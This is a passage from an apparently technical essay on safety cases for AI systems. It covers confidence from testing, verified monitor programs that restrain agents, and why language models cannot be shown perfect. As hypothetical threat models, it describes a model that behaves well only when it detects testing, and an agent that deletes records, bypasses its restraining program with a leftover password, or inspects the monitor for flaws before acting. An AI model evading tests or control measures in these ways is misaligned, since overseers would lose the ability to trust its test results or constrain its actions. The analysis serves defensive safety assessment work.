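If the program may be perfect, clean tests cannot undermine confidence in this way, because a perfect program would pass any number of them. But confidence may never reach certainty. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts with a 70% belief in perfection and a 10% belief in linked results can reach at most about 87.5% worst-case confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. An AI model that detects tests and behaves well only during them would produce linked results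 of this kind.

### Safety cases for systems that contain AI

Engineers combine proofs and measured failure rates in a safety case. As Littlewood and Rushby describe it, the argument starts by listing the events to avoid and how often each would be tolerable. Claims about the whole system rest on claims about its parts, and one part may have a proof while another has only test results.

Suppose that the agent whose only route to a company's database is a small program that provably never deletes anything tries to delete records in one realistic task out of 1,000. An assessor sees a 1% chance that the program is flawed despite its proof. The two-channel result then limits the chance of a deletion to 10^-5 per task. Suppose the assessor also sees a one in 10,000 chance that the agent can bypass the program, perhaps with a password that someone left in a file. If we assume that an agent able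 to bypass the program always deletes records, the limit rises to about 1.1 × 10^-4. Most of that comes from the possible bypass, so a better proof would hardly reduce it, though a search for stray passwords might.

This arrangement has a precedent in aviation. Littlewood and Rushby report that under aircraft guidelines, a monitor built to level A, the strictest standard, can supervise a main program built only to level C, and the pair counts as meeting level A.

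However, one step of the two-channel argument is weaker for AI. A flaw in a reactor's backup does not affect how often the main channel fails. But a capable agent might inspect the program that restrains it and try to delete records only after finding a flaw. The agent's failures would then depend on the flaw, so multiplying the two probabilities would no longer be justified. The limit would rise from one in 100,000 to 1%, the chance that the small program has a flaw. Testing the agent with a flawless version of that program would not reveal this dependence. Attackers could have the same effect by looking for flaws and then instructing the agent to use them.

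A monitor can also do harm by intervening when it shouldn't. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The plane really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. A program that blocks an AI system's actions could likewise stop one that people urgently need, so a safety case has to count false alarms as well as missed dangers.

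### Can the model itself be perfect?

A developer who applies the single-program formula to the AI model itself, without the small program, will find it hard to justify a 90% belief that the model is perfect. With that belief, 10,000 clean tests would bring the risk on the next use down to 4 in a million. Bertolino and Strigini find a belief above 90% plausible when a program does something very simple in a few lines of thoroughly checked code, or when the claim covers only certain kinds of failure and rigorous checks or proofs have ruled those out. A large language model is not simple, and nobody has a proof that rules out harmful answers.

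Perfection is even less plausible for language models because of how they produce text. Unless developers restrict the choice of tokens, sampling gives every possible text a probability above zero. If any of those texts would violate the safety property, the model is imperfect by construction. Salako and Zhao reach a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. They say nobody can expect the cars' software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, so they assume a failure rate above zero from the start.

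A weaker claim is that a model's failure rate is so close to zero that the difference doesn't matter. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study a "quasi-perfect" backup of this kind in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that evidence for such a claim could come from similar products that have run for a long time without failing. AI developers have little such evidence, because each new model comes from a new training run and often has new abilities. If the failure rate is not exactly zero, even a slight suspicion that test results are linked can eventually make additional clean tests lower confidence in the model.

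The case for perfection is much stronger for a small verified program, but even then little evidence supports it. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting statistics on how often verification misses faults. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check whether confidence in the absence of faults predicts operation without failures. The 123 software libraries for which Claude proved security properties in 2026 could provide some of the missing data, if someone records how many later fail in ways that the proofs should have ruled out.
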